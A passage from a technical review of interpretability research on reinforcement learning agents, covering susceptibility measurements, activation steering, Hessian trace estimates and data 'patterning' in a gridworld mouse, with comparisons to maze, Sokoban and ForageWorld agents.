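| 0.7 | 33% | 77 of 100 |

Elliott and colleagues put the uniform figure at around 15% when discussing this experiment, but their detailed count is 12.9%. With either figure, the effect is large and grows with the number of extra Right starts. It may be larger than measured, because the count excludes runs in which Right and another direction both stand out.

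They measured the susceptibilities by sampling with the cheese placed uniformly, even though the agents had trained on the biased mixture. The result therefore cannot come from the sampler giving extra weight to Right starts. This makes it stronger evidence than the two clouds in agents trained with α below 1, which did not appear consistently under uniform sampling.

The experiment shows that the measurement responds to a known change in training, but not that the network uses a separate algorithm for Right starts. At η = 0.8, the agent practises Right starts almost six times as often as under uniform training, so it may learn them more securely. Disturbing the weights would then reduce its return from those starts by less, which could lower their susceptibilities even without a separate algorithm.

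Under uniform training, all four straight directions are equally common, so practice cannot explain the distinguished directions in the same way. But the starting weights might make one direction easier to learn and so give it a head start. A researcher could check this by computing the exact return for each direction during the first few hundred updates. If the direction the network learns first usually becomes the distinguished one, a head start could explain both results.

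Combining this intervention with the earlier test of starting weights would also be useful. One set of starting weights led to a distinguished Left direction in every rerun under uniform training. Training from those weights with extra Right starts would show how much data it takes to overcome the initial preference.

### Runs that visited or skipped phase 2

A network's history might also affect its susceptibilities. Elliott and colleagues tested this by comparing the 79 agents that visited phase 2 with the 25 that skipped it. As described earlier, the two groups differed at the end of training, but not significantly when the researchers measured each agent 6,000 updates after it entered phase 3. This comparison is observational, because all the agents trained on the same mixture and the researchers did not control which ones skipped phase 2.

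If phase 2 left a simpler subroutine behind, the Down-Right starts should have unusually low susceptibilities in the agents that visited it. The comparison therefore uses

Δ = χ_Down-Right − (χ_Down-Left + χ_Up-Left + χ_Up-Right) / 3,

where each χ is an average over the starts in that direction, measured in the second feedforward layer.

At the end of training, Δ was lower in the agents that had visited phase 2 than in those that had not. This was true even when the sampler placed the cheese uniformly (p = 0.000024), so the sampling mixture does not explain the difference.

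Time spent in phase 3 is a better explanation, because the difference between directions shrinks during that phase, and agents that visit phase 2 have less time left in phase 3.

The correlation between Δ and the time spent in phase 2 supports this:

| Time of measurement | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint in phase 3 | −0.21 | −0.40 to −0.003 |
| 6,000 updates after entering phase 3 | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
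| End of training | −0.37 | −0.53 to −0.18 |

The correlation is strongest at the end of training, when agents differ in how long they have been in phase 3. A fading trace of phase 2 should be strongest just after the agent leaves that phase. The first two measurements remove the difference in time spent in phase 3, and both give a correlation of about −0.2.

This weak correlation could still be a small trace of phase 2, because a non-significant result with only 25 skipped runs does not rule out a small effect. But agents that spend longer in phase 2 also tend to enter phase 3 after more training, and matching the time spent in phase 3 does not remove that difference.

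(The main text gives p = 0.0013 for the correlation at the end of training, while the appendix gives 0.00013. A correlation of −0.367 across 104 runs gives the appendix's value.)

Changing the training data could turn this comparison into an experiment. A researcher could make two copies of each agent in phase 1, train one on uniformly placed cheese until it reaches phase 3, and train the other on the usual mixture so that it has a chance to visit phase 2. Both copies would then train on the usual mixture for the same number of updates in phase 3. Any remaining difference in Δ would be better evidence that the path has a lasting effect, though the copies would still have trained on different data before phase 3.

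### Choosing training data from susceptibilities

The interventions on the mouse used training data changed by hand. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead start with a desired change inside the network and use the susceptibilities to calculate which training data should produce it.

Let μ be a list of measurements of the network, such as the average loss while each part varies, and let h describe the mixture of training data. For a small change in the mixture,

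dμ = χ dh,

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. Patterning reverses this relationship:

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired effect, if any change can. Suppose a measurement rises by 3 for each unit of extra weight on one group of examples, and by 1 for each unit on another. The smallest change that raises the measurement by 1 adds 0.3 to the first group's weight and 0.1 to the second's.

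Wang and Murfet first tried this on the mechanism that continues repeated sequences in a language model with 3 million parameters. They changed the weight given during training to the word fragments most closely linked to this mechanism, and trained four models for each setting. With a weight of zero, the mechanism almost failed to form. With a weight of four, it formed earlier and more strongly, often using three attention heads for the final copying step instead of the usual one or two.

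This has the same weakness as the streak experiment. The flagged fragments mostly continue repeated sequences, so anyone who knew what the mechanism does could have guessed that removing them would suppress it. The change also had side effects, including altered responses to numbers and parts of words.

Their other experiment is more persuasive. They trained small networks to recognise correctly nested parentheses. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking that the two counts were equal. Testing it on the omitted strings showed which rule it had learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

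Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to look for examples that should make one rule more complex than the other. They then built two new training sets and trained 100 networks on each:

| Training set | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

An "almost nested" string is a correct string followed by two extra closing parentheses. Adding more of these strings made all 100 networks count parentheses instead of checking the nesting, although near misses could have taught the nesting rule more precisely. The counting and nesting rules both reject every string added in either new set, so the added strings gave no evidence about which rule was correct. The two sets also pushed the networks toward opposite rules, so adding near misses in general cannot explain both results.

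The "almost equal" strings worked for a different reason than intended. The numbers of opening and closing parentheses in these strings differ by two, and Wang and Murfet expected them to make the counting rule more complex. Instead, the measured LLC fell for both rules, and fell more for the nesting rule. They suggest that the changes were too large for a formula that assumes very small ones. Another possible cause is that the covariance leaves out the direct effect of new data on the measured loss, so its sign does not reliably show whether a solution becomes simpler.

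Another limitation is the amount of compute required. In the language-model experiment, calculating enough susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model once. Wang and Murfet suggest reducing this by training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, or by changing the data only during short critical periods.

Elliott and colleagues tried patterning informally on the mouse. They took the direction that separates the two clouds in phase 3, used the pseudo-inverse to calculate a new mixture of start states, and trained agents on it. The results were not clear enough to pursue.

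They do not say why, but at least two reasons are plausible. One is noise, because the pseudo-inverse divides by the strength of each pattern in the susceptibilities and so magnifies errors in weak patterns. Early in phase 3, a single pattern usually explains at least 95% of the variation, which leaves the other five weak. If the chosen direction depended even partly on them, estimation errors could have dominated the new mixture.

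The other possible reason is that susceptibilities measured in phase 3 describe the network at that point, while a new mixture used from the start of training also changes phases 1 and 2. A fairer test would switch to the new mixture only when the agent enters phase 3, then check whether the two clouds move as predicted over the next few hundred updates.

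## Testing the measurements against steering and sampled regret

Susceptibilities depend entirely on the SGLD sampler. Extra training on Right starts changed the groups of start states as expected, but the groups might still reflect how the sampler disturbs the network more than how the network chooses its moves. Elliott and colleagues have not systematically checked whether the groups persist under other sampler settings. Watching the mouse can't resolve this, because in phase 3 it goes straight to the cheese from every direction. A good check therefore has to examine the network's internals without using the sampler.

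They chose activation steering, following Mini and colleagues' *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Steering adds a vector to the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, without changing the weights. A distinguished direction is one whose start states form a separate group with low susceptibilities. They reasoned that if the network uses a more specialised algorithm for that direction, it should be harder to steer the mouse away from the cheese there.

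### Turning the mouse around

The test works on one layer at a time:

1. Place the mouse in line with the cheese, for example with the cheese three cells to its left, and record the layer's activations a.
2. Mirror the cheese around the mouse, so that it is three cells to the right, and record the activations a_M.
3. Put the cheese back and add s × (a_M − a) to the layer's activations. Raise s through 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and so on, up to 100, until the mouse's most probable move no longer leads to the cheese.
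4. Narrow down the value of s where this happens to within 0.01.
5. Repeat for every usable position and average s over each of the four straight directions.

A position is usable if the unsteered mouse heads for the cheese and the cheese's mirrored position is inside the grid. The second condition leaves at most 275 of the 605 start states in each direction, all with the cheese no more than five cells away.

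For each run, the test statistic X is the average threshold s of the distinguished directions minus that of the other straight directions. A positive X means the distinguished directions are harder to steer.

At s = 1, the layer's activations are exactly those for the mirrored cheese. Later layers receive only these activations, so the mouse acts as it would if the cheese were on the other side. For a competent mouse, the threshold therefore lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the way to the mirrored activations at which the mouse turns. Elliott and colleagues do not state this interpretation.

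It also follows that the thresholds for opposite directions are linked. Steering a Right start moves its activations towards those of a Left start, and steering that Left start follows the same line in reverse. If the mouse switches directly from left to right 60% of the way along, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. Right can therefore be hard to steer only if Left is easy, and the four averages contain only about two independent numbers.

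### Results with uniformly placed cheese

At α = 1, 80 of 101 runs had one or two distinguished directions at update 2,000, and 79 of these gave valid thresholds for all four directions:

| Layer | Mean X | p | Runs with X above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | −0.025 | 0.011 | 37% |
| Convolutional block 2 | +0.009 | 0.37 | 54% |
| Convolutional block 3 | +0.073 | 0.00000004 | 68% |
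| Feedforward layer 1 | +0.080 | 0.000000002 | 72% |
| Feedforward layer 2 | +0.076 | 0.000000003 | 76% |

From the third convolutional block on, the distinguished directions are clearly harder to steer on average. In the first block, there is weak evidence that they are easier to steer, but the effect would just miss the usual 5% level after correcting for testing five layers. Early layers may differ because they still hold something close to a picture of the grid. Halfway between the original and mirrored activations, that picture would contain two faint pieces of cheese, and the test would mostly show which one the rest of the network follows.

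The effect is modest. An X of 0.076 means that the mouse goes in a distinguished direction for about 54% to 56% of the way, where 50% would mean no preference. In about a quarter of the runs, X has the wrong sign even in the best layer. But the average result is solid, since all 15 rules that Elliott and colleagues tried for identifying distinguished directions gave a significant effect at α = 1.

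The effect is much larger in agents trained on extra Right starts. In runs where 20% extra Right starts had made Right the only distinguished direction, the mean of X was 2.27 times its standard deviation, compared with 0.57 times in ordinary α = 1 runs with a single distinguished direction.

Because steering uses no posterior samples, the sampler cannot have produced this agreement. But resistance to steering need not come from a separate algorithm. The mouse may simply be more certain of its move in some directions, and the second feedforward layer shows how closely certainty and resistance are linked. Only the policy layer follows it, and that layer just multiplies and adds. If the test adds its vector after the layer's ReLU, the four scores therefore change in a straight line as s grows, and the threshold is

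s = m / (m + m′),

as long as neither up nor down takes over on the way. Here m is the lead of left over right in the original position, and m′ is the lead of right over left in the mirrored one. Each lead is the logarithm of the ratio between two of the mouse's move probabilities. With leads of 9 and 6, for instance, the threshold is 9/15, or 0.6.

In that case, anyone could calculate the threshold for this layer from the policy alone. The structure that susceptibilities reveal would be visible in the tiny probabilities of the mouse's wrong moves, so Elliott and colleagues' claim that it is invisible in the policy holds only if we look just at which move the mouse prefers. The results for the third convolutional block and the first feedforward layer are more informative, because later ReLUs make their thresholds depend on more than a ratio of leads.

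Random vectors would make a useful control. In a gridworld with two routes to the goal, *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) compares several ways of steering the agent towards one route against a random-activation baseline. For the mouse, a researcher could replace a_M − a with a random vector of the same length. If distinguished directions resisted random vectors just as well, their resistance would have little to do with how the network represents the cheese's direction.

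### Results at α = 0.5 and 0.6

When the cheese was often in the corner, Elliott and colleagues used their looser rule for distinguished directions and steered the second feedforward layer. They also ranked the four straight directions in each run, once from lowest to highest susceptibility and once from hardest to easiest to steer. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings always agree.

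| Agents | Time of measurement | t-statistic for X | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | Start of phase 3 | 9.3 (66 runs) | 0.45 |
| α = 0.5 | End of training | 12.8 (41 runs) | 0.49 |
| α = 0.6 | Start of phase 3 | 2.6 (29 runs) | 0.34 |
| α = 0.6 | End of training | Not significant under any rule | 0.15 |

For the third row, the main text gives a rank correlation of 0.31. The t-statistic at α = 0.6 is weak partly because the rule finds groups in few of these runs. Several other rules find groups in more than 60 runs and give t-statistics between 5.3 and 7.3.

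At α = 0.5, the mean X was +0.12 at the start of phase 3 and +0.25 at the end. Both effects are larger than at α = 1, but always guessing Right and Down, without measuring any susceptibilities, would give similar values: +0.13 at the start and +0.21 at the end, over all 104 runs.

Elliott and colleagues tested whether susceptibilities add anything to this guess by fitting formulas to the thresholds of 64 runs. At the start of phase 3, the fixed guess explains 25.0% of the variation. Adding susceptibilities sampled with uniformly placed cheese raises this to 28.0% (p = 0.0008), whereas adding those sampled with the training mixture doesn't help. At the end, the uniform-cheese susceptibilities raise it from 42.0% to 44.0%. The fit treats the four directions of a run as separate observations, although opposite thresholds are tied, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Susceptibilities do better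 at α = 0.6, where the best formula at the start of phase 3 uses only those sampled with uniform cheese.

At α = 1, the distinguished directions vary from run to run, so no fixed guess works. Those runs are therefore the better evidence that susceptibilities detect something about the individual network.

### Regret by direction

For the second check, Elliott and colleagues disturb all the weights with SGLD, as they do to estimate the LLC, and compute the average regret of the disturbed copies separately for Right, Left, Up and Down starts. The sampler still uses the overall regret, because if it used only the regret from Right starts, it would drift towards a policy that always moves left.

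This gives four numbers per run that measure how much each skill degrades when the weights change. Early in phase 3, they correlate well with the susceptibilities of the same directions (0.77 in 20 runs at α = 1 and 0.87 in 30 runs at α = 0.6).

But the two measurements are far from independent. The susceptibility estimator contains the term

avg_C[G − G*] × avg_full[G_s],

with avg_C taken over samples that vary one part of the network and avg_full over samples that vary all of it. Averaged over the starts in one direction, the second factor is exactly that direction's sampled regret. The first factor is positive and the same for every direction. A direction with a high sampled regret therefore tends to get a high susceptibility by construction, unless the estimator's other terms cancel the effect.

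The researchers used separate chains for each direction, so random errors in one direction do not affect another. Separate chains do not remove the shared term or any bias common to all SGLD chains. In phase 3, the disturbed copies perform on average nearly as badly as an intact phase 2 mouse, so both measurements may largely reflect which skills survive large disturbances.

A fairer comparison would correlate the sampled regret with only the covariance part of the susceptibility, which can be computed from the existing samples. A check without SGLD could follow *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, which first measures how much repeated continuations from the same checkpoint differ, then changes the optimiser and measures what the network does as training continues. For the mouse, a researcher could continue training several copies of a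 checkpoint with one direction removed and see whether the directions with high sampled regret are also the first to deteriorate.

### What declines while behaviour stays fixed

The policy barely changes during phase 3, so any change in a measurement there must come from something finer than the mouse's choice of moves. Elliott and colleagues followed four quantities through this phase in ten runs at α = 0.6:

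- the LLC;
- the Hessian trace, which adds up how sharply regret curves in every direction of weight space;
- the distance between the centres of the two susceptibility groups, divided by the spread within them;
- the regret asymmetry A, the standard deviation of the sampled regret over the four straight directions.

In one representative run, A was 0.26 at the start of phase 3, which is very large given that the best possible return from straight starts averages only about 0.94. Disturbing the weights must have destroyed much of the mouse's skill in some directions and left most of it in others.

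All four quantities tend to fall during training. Their rank correlations with the update number are −0.99 for the LLC, −0.79 for A, −0.52 for the group distance and −0.49 for the Hessian trace. Elliott and colleagues call this a coordinated decline and take it as evidence that training gradually removes the network's special treatment of some directions.

However, any two quantities that fall over time will correlate with each other, even if they have nothing else in common. If time is the only link, their correlation should be roughly the product of their correlations with time:

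| Pair | Measured correlation | Expected from time alone |
|---|---|---|
| LLC and Hessian trace | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| LLC and group distance | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LLC and A | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Hessian trace and group distance | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hessian trace and A | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Group distance and A | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The correlations are so close to their expected values that they add almost no evidence beyond the fact that each quantity falls. Only the last pair's correlation is noticeably above its expected value, and 0.41 is still inside its 95% interval (0.35 to 0.68). If one process drove all four quantities, a checkpoint with an unusually low LLC for its age should also tend to have an unusually low A. Correlating the deviations from each run's trend would test this.

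### Estimating the Hessian trace

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of all second derivatives of the regret. For 197,444 weights it has about 39 billion entries, too many to compute in full. Hutchinson's method estimates its trace, the sum of the diagonal, by averaging vᵀHv over many random vectors v whose entries are each 1 or −1.

An example with two weights shows why this works. If the diagonal entries are a and c and the other two are both b, the vector (1, 1) gives a + c + 2b and (1, −1) gives a + c − 2b. Their average is a + c, which is the trace. Hv can be computed without the whole table because it is the gradient of a single number, the dot product of the regret's gradient and v.

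Elliott and colleagues used 1,000 random vectors and 300 episodes for each estimate. In a trial on one checkpoint, 50 vectors gave an estimate of 18,627 and 1,000 gave 26,838, with a standard error of 3.6%.

Differentiating the REINFORCE formula a second time to get second derivatives leaves out a term, because the weights affect which episodes occur as well as how probable the moves in a given episode are. Suppose a mouse chooses between a good move worth 1 and a wasted one worth 0.96, and almost always picks the good one. Without the extra term, the curvature comes out about 25 times too large. Elliott and colleagues do not mention this term. Differentiating the exact regret twice would avoid both this problem and the noise from sampling episodes.

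The Hessian trace gives much weaker support for simplification than the LLC does:

| Agents | Runs where the LLC fell | Median LLC, end ÷ start | Runs where the trace fell | Median trace, end ÷ start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 30 of 30 | 0.52 | 16 of 30 | 0.87 |
| α = 0.6 | 29 of 30 | 0.36 | 19 of 30 | 0.77 |
| α = 1 | 28 of 28 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 | 0.43 |

Sixteen of 30 is close to chance, and 19 of 30 is not significantly better. When the Hessian trace was estimated with the cheese placed uniformly, it fell in only 6 of 20 runs at α = 0.6. Runs with a larger fall in the LLC also did not show a larger fall in the trace. The LLC may still be right, because a few very steep directions can dominate a trace, while the LLC depends more on how many directions matter. But at α values other than 1, the trace is poor evidence for a general simplification.

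### Steering differences outlast the susceptibility groups

Steering does not become more even during phase 3, although it should if training evened out the network's treatment of different directions. At α = 1, the strict rule finds distinguished directions in 80 of 101 runs early in phase 3 but in only 2 of 97 at the end of training. Yet the directions that stood out early are still harder to steer at the end, and by a wider margin. In the second feedforward layer, their mean X rises from +0.076 to +0.127. Susceptibilities measured at the end predict steering at the end much less well than the early ones do. Even with a far looser rule, they give a mean X of only +0.024, which is not significant.

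Elliott and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry has several components, and that steering detects one that does not fade. They leave open three accounts of phase 3 as a whole. The network's ways of handling different starts may become equally complex, the network may reorganise without becoming simpler, or everything may shrink in proportion until the differences are too small to detect.

Growing certainty could produce the last of these. Suppose the correct move leads its opposite by 6 in one direction and by 4 in the other, and both leads double during phase 3. The steering threshold stays at 0.6, because it depends only on the ratio of the two leads. But the chance of a wrong move falls from 0.25% to 0.0006% in the first direction and from 1.8% to 0.03% in the second. The difference between the directions shrinks by a factor of almost 50, so measurements based on regret would show them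 becoming much more even.

A researcher could test this by taking a checkpoint from the end of training and dividing all the policy layer's weights and biases by the same number, chosen to make the mouse as uncertain as it was early in phase 3. This would not change any steering threshold, because the moves would keep the same ranking. If the susceptibility groups reappeared, the mouse's growing certainty had hidden them. If they did not, something in the earlier layers really had evened out, and steering must be detecting something else.

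### Right and Down resist steering without a flag

At α = 0.5, Right and Down are harder to steer than Left and Up in nearly every run. The difference in thresholds is +0.25 in the 41 runs where susceptibilities at the end of training single out Right and Down, and still +0.17 in the other 63. Elliott and colleagues say that the mechanism is unclear and conclude that susceptibilities capture only part of what steering detects. They also consider the possibility that susceptibilities only reflect the fact that Right and Down are always harder to steer. The fitted formulas are slight evidence against this.

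The training mixture could explain the general pattern. When the cheese is in the corner, moving left or up is always correct. At α = 0.5, Right starts make up 6.25% of episodes and Left starts 2.1%, so the mouse practises walking left to the cheese three times as often as walking right. More practice probably makes it more certain, which raises the threshold. The strong steering effect in agents trained with extra Right starts fits this explanation well.

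To test whether practice is enough, a researcher could train agents with uniformly placed cheese but make Right and Down starts three times as common as Left and Up starts. These agents would have no reason to seek the corner, so they would not go through phase 2. If their steering difference were also near +0.2, no special subroutine would be needed to explain the asymmetry. If it were much smaller, the corner episodes or the earlier phases must contribute something more. Susceptibilities would still have to explain why the difference varies between runs.

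### Runs that skipped phase 2 are more lopsided

A phase 2 mouse already handles Right and Down starts well. If phase 2 left behind a special subroutine for them, agents that had visited it should show a larger steering difference than agents that had gone directly from phase 1 to phase 3. The opposite happened:

| Steering difference, Right and Down minus Left and Up | Visited phase 2 (79 runs) | Skipped phase 2 (25 runs) |
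|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint in phase 3 | +0.111 | +0.193 |
| End of training | +0.176 | +0.297 |

Both gaps are significant (p = 0.0004 and p = 0.0001). The steering difference grows during phase 3, and agents that skip phase 2 spend longer in phase 3, which may explain why the gap is wider at the end. The extra time cannot explain the gap at the first checkpoint, which is already two thirds as large as the final gap.

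Elliott and colleagues leave open whether a real subroutine was quickly erased or the transition had only a passing effect. Either would explain why visitors show no extra asymmetry, but not why they show less.

The fixed preference for up and left in phase 1 might better explain the gap in how hard the agents are to steer. To reach phase 2, the mouse has to make this preference depend on walls and cheese. An agent that skips phase 2 may carry more of the fixed preference into phase 3, which would make Left and Up starts easier to steer. A researcher could easily test this conjecture by averaging the policy layer's scores over all start states and checking whether agents that skipped phase 2 have a stronger overall preference for left over right and for up over down. If they do, the researcher could adjust the layer's four biases to remove that preference and repeat the steering test. The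 preference would explain the gap if the two groups of agents then became equally hard to steer.

The starting weights could also affect both the path and the final asymmetry. To rule this out, a researcher could make many copies of each phase 1 checkpoint and train each copy on different random episodes. If some copies of a checkpoint visited phase 2 and others skipped it, any gap in final asymmetry between them would have to come from what happened after phase 1, because they share the same earlier history.

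### What a method must show

An interpretability method tested on this agent should first give the right answer where the answer is known. For example, it should show that the convolutional blocks play a small role in phase 1. Susceptibilities and the weight-restricted LLC both show this, but it is a weak test because we can already infer the answer from the agent's behaviour.

A harder requirement is that a measurement predict another one better than an easily computed alternative does. For steering, the alternatives are a fixed guess of Right and Down, the frequency of each start in training, and the mouse's certainty about its moves. Elliott and colleagues tested only the first. At α = 1, where the fixed guess does not apply, the early susceptibilities predict steering, but nobody has compared them with the mouse's certainty. The measurement being predicted also must not share terms with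 the one predicting it, and sampled regret does.

The method should also work on single networks. A researcher with one trained agent cannot average over 79 runs, and a sign that is right in 76% of runs is of limited use. They would at least need to know how reliable each measurement is. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* estimates the error in each susceptibility from the spread between independent chains, and the mouse's five chains per measurement would allow the same estimate.

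Finally, the researcher should say before measuring what result would count as a failure. For example, the idea that phase 2 leaves a simpler subroutine behind implied that visitors would be harder to steer from Right and Down starts, and that prediction failed. If no failure condition is set in advance, almost any disagreement between two methods can be explained by saying that they measure different aspects of the network.

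## How far results from a toy agent carry over

Researchers have also studied the internals of reinforcement learning agents that are larger than the gridworld mouse and have harder tasks. This work suggests which checks are still possible when researchers can't compute the exact regret or train a hundred copies of the agent.

| Agent | Known beforehand | Findings | Main check | Development during training |
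|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse on an open grid | Exact regret, three stages of behaviour | Groups of start states with different susceptibilities | Changes to the training data, steering | Followed stage by stage |
| Mouse in a maze | It sometimes seeks the corner instead of the cheese | Eleven channels that track the cheese | Edits to those channels redirect the mouse | Finished network only |
| Sokoban players | They solve more levels after a pause to "think" | Plans in the network's memory | Edits to the plan change the route | Early checkpoints compared in one study |
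| Foragers in ForageWorld | Reward and survival time | Exploration loops, memory of food patches | Prediction of positions from the network's memory | Learning curves and learning dynamics |

### The maze network

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze mouse with the cheese always in a 5 by 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ignores it and walks to that corner. Mini and colleagues examined the trained network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They already knew about this fault, but not its cause. The network has 3.5 million weights, about 18 times as many as the gridworld mouse's.

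In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, a formula based on three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same.

The researchers found that eleven of the 128 channels in one convolutional layer track the cheese. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that the layer produces. They tested these eleven by replacing their values with values from another maze. This changed the mouse's preferred move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels carry a little more information than the cheese's position.

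Changing one of 32,768 activations was often enough to send the maze mouse to a place the researchers had chosen. This test is more specific than the one on the gridworld mouse, which measured only how hard it was to turn the mouse away from the cheese. But moving the real cheese redirected the maze mouse more reliably than editing all eleven channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. These experiments don't show when the channels formed.

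### Agents that plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A network design called DRC has a grid-shaped memory that it updates several times per move, but no built-in model of the game. Researchers already knew that it plays as if it planned ahead, because it solves more levels when it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move.

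Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. For each square, they trained one probe to predict from the network's memory whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction, and another to predict how the player would enter it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, and their predictions improved while the agent waited. The decoded plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

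To check that the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' vectors to the network's memory to make the agent choose the long one. Adding them in the last layer worked in 98.8% of trials for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route. Vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length, worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. A strong enough disturbance can therefore produce the intended detour by accident, so the steering test on the gridworld mouse needs the same control.

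Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plans of another DRC network without probes. They inspected all 96 of its memory channels by hand and found that 59 hold the future path of a box or the player. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved, while erasing the other 37 caused a 10.5% drop. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

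They then traced how the network's filters extend a path one square at a time, and inferred that stronger filters should keep longer paths stable. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but after they multiplied these filters by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level. This is impressive evidence for the explanation, because they used it to produce a behaviour the agent had not shown before. Four more networks had similar channels and filters, although 21 of the 96 channels in the main network remain unexplained.

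Of the two studies, the one by Bush and colleagues provides more evidence about training. They saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. Checkpoints with more readable plans also gained more from extra thinking time. This correlation is consistent with the plans producing the gain, but it would also appear if both quantities simply rose during training. A researcher could test whether planning emerges suddenly by plotting each quantity against training time and checking whether the rise speeds up after a plateau.

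### Foragers without a known best strategy

ForageWorld is a much messier environment, where the agent sees a 9-by-11-cell window of a 96-by-96-cell arena and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food runs out locally and returns slowly, and every episode has a new arena. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with recurrent memory on this task and studied them with methods from research on animals.

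It is harder here to say even what the agent should do. According to the text of the paper, the agent earns positive reward only while health, food, drink and energy are all above half. But the published formula,

0.1 × (1 + the sum of four signs),

where each sign is +1 above half and −1 below, still pays 0.3 when one of the four is low and 0.1 when two are. An agent that let itself go hungry for a while could therefore be following its incentives perfectly well.

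The agents first explored in loops that returned to the starting point, then moved directly between food patches they had found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call these behaviors phases. They occur within one episode, while the weights stay fixed, unlike the gridworld mouse's stages, which occur over the course of training.

In a later summary with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that a decoder could use the agent's memory to predict its position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They take this as a strong sign of planning. The evidence is weaker than in Sokoban, because an agent's present position and heading can already partly predict where it will be. The researchers had also added position tracking as a training objective. A stricter test would compare the memory decoder with one given the agent's position, heading and known food patches. Editing the memory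 to send the agent to a different patch would be an even stronger test.

### Looking for stages in larger agents

Some of the reasons for stages should also apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time and gets a reward only for a correct answer. A common training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that group. With four answers per group, this would happen in 96% of groups on this kind of problem. As with the gridworld mouse, success would have to become more common before learning could speed up.

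However, a language model usually trains on many kinds of problem at once. If the score on each kind plateaus and then jumps, but at different times, the average score can climb smoothly. A researcher would need to plot a curve for each kind of problem to see the stages, just as the mouse's stages show up only in individual runs.

The OLMo-2 experiment described earlier comes close to answering this question, but it used short bursts of reinforcement learning only to test checkpoints of a language model, so its stages belong to the model's earlier training. Other experiments may be under way. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Timaeus has uploaded models whose names suggest that its researchers are training Pythia language models by reinforcement learning, including one with about a billion weights and a reward based on sentiment, but the names don't indicate any results. A sentiment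 reward is probably graded, which would let the model learn from almost every answer. If so, the account based on rare rewards would predict a shorter plateau than for problems with only right and wrong answers.

### What changes without exact regret

In most environments, researchers have to estimate regret from rollouts, which are episodes the agent plays using its current weights. They usually don't know the best possible return, but they don't need it to estimate the LLC or susceptibilities. The LLC estimate depends on the difference in regret between a checkpoint and its disturbed copies, so the best possible return cancels. In a susceptibility, it only adds a constant to one side of a covariance, which leaves the covariance unchanged.

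Noise in the rollouts is a bigger problem. The regret G appears on both sides of the covariance behind a susceptibility, Cov(G − G*, G − G_s). Using one estimate of G from m episodes on both sides adds about v/m to every susceptibility, where v is the variance of the return between episodes. When about half of the episodes fail, v is roughly 0.2, so 100 episodes would add 0.002. The typical spread of the mouse's susceptibilities in phase 2 is only 0.0031. If G_s comes from separate episodes, the shift is the same for every start state, so researchers could still group start states by their susceptibilities but could not trust the signs of those susceptibilities. Estimating G from a different batch of episodes on each side removes the shift, but it requires more episodes and still leaves ordinary noise.

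Researchers also can't list all the start states of a larger environment. An 8 by 8 Sokoban board without inner walls allows about 17 trillion ways to place the player, four boxes and four targets on separate squares. Elliott and colleagues suggest sampling start states instead. Sampling would probably find large groups, such as the mouse's directions, but could easily miss small ones. The two streaks whose removal from training delayed phase 3 contain only 20 of 14,520 start states. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one or two of those 20 on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none.

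The theory applies to fewer environments than the measurements do, because its main theorem excludes most random environments. Sokoban avoids this problem because its moves are deterministic, but ForageWorld's wandering food animals and intermittent predators introduce randomness. A researcher could still run the sampler on a ForageWorld agent, but would have no theorem for interpreting the resulting number.

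### One environment, one algorithm, one group

Almost all the evidence about susceptibilities in reinforcement learning comes from work by researchers at Timaeus on agents trained with plain REINFORCE in the cheese-in-the-corner environment. The two main papers share most of their authors and choose sampler settings the same way. If those settings distort the results, the papers' findings could agree and still be wrong.

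The evidence from the Sokoban work is stronger. The two teams studied separately trained networks, one given symbols as input and the other pictures, and used different methods to read the plans. Each team found that its network searched from both ends. The teams share an author, so the replication is not fully independent, but a quirk of one network or one probe could hardly explain the agreement.

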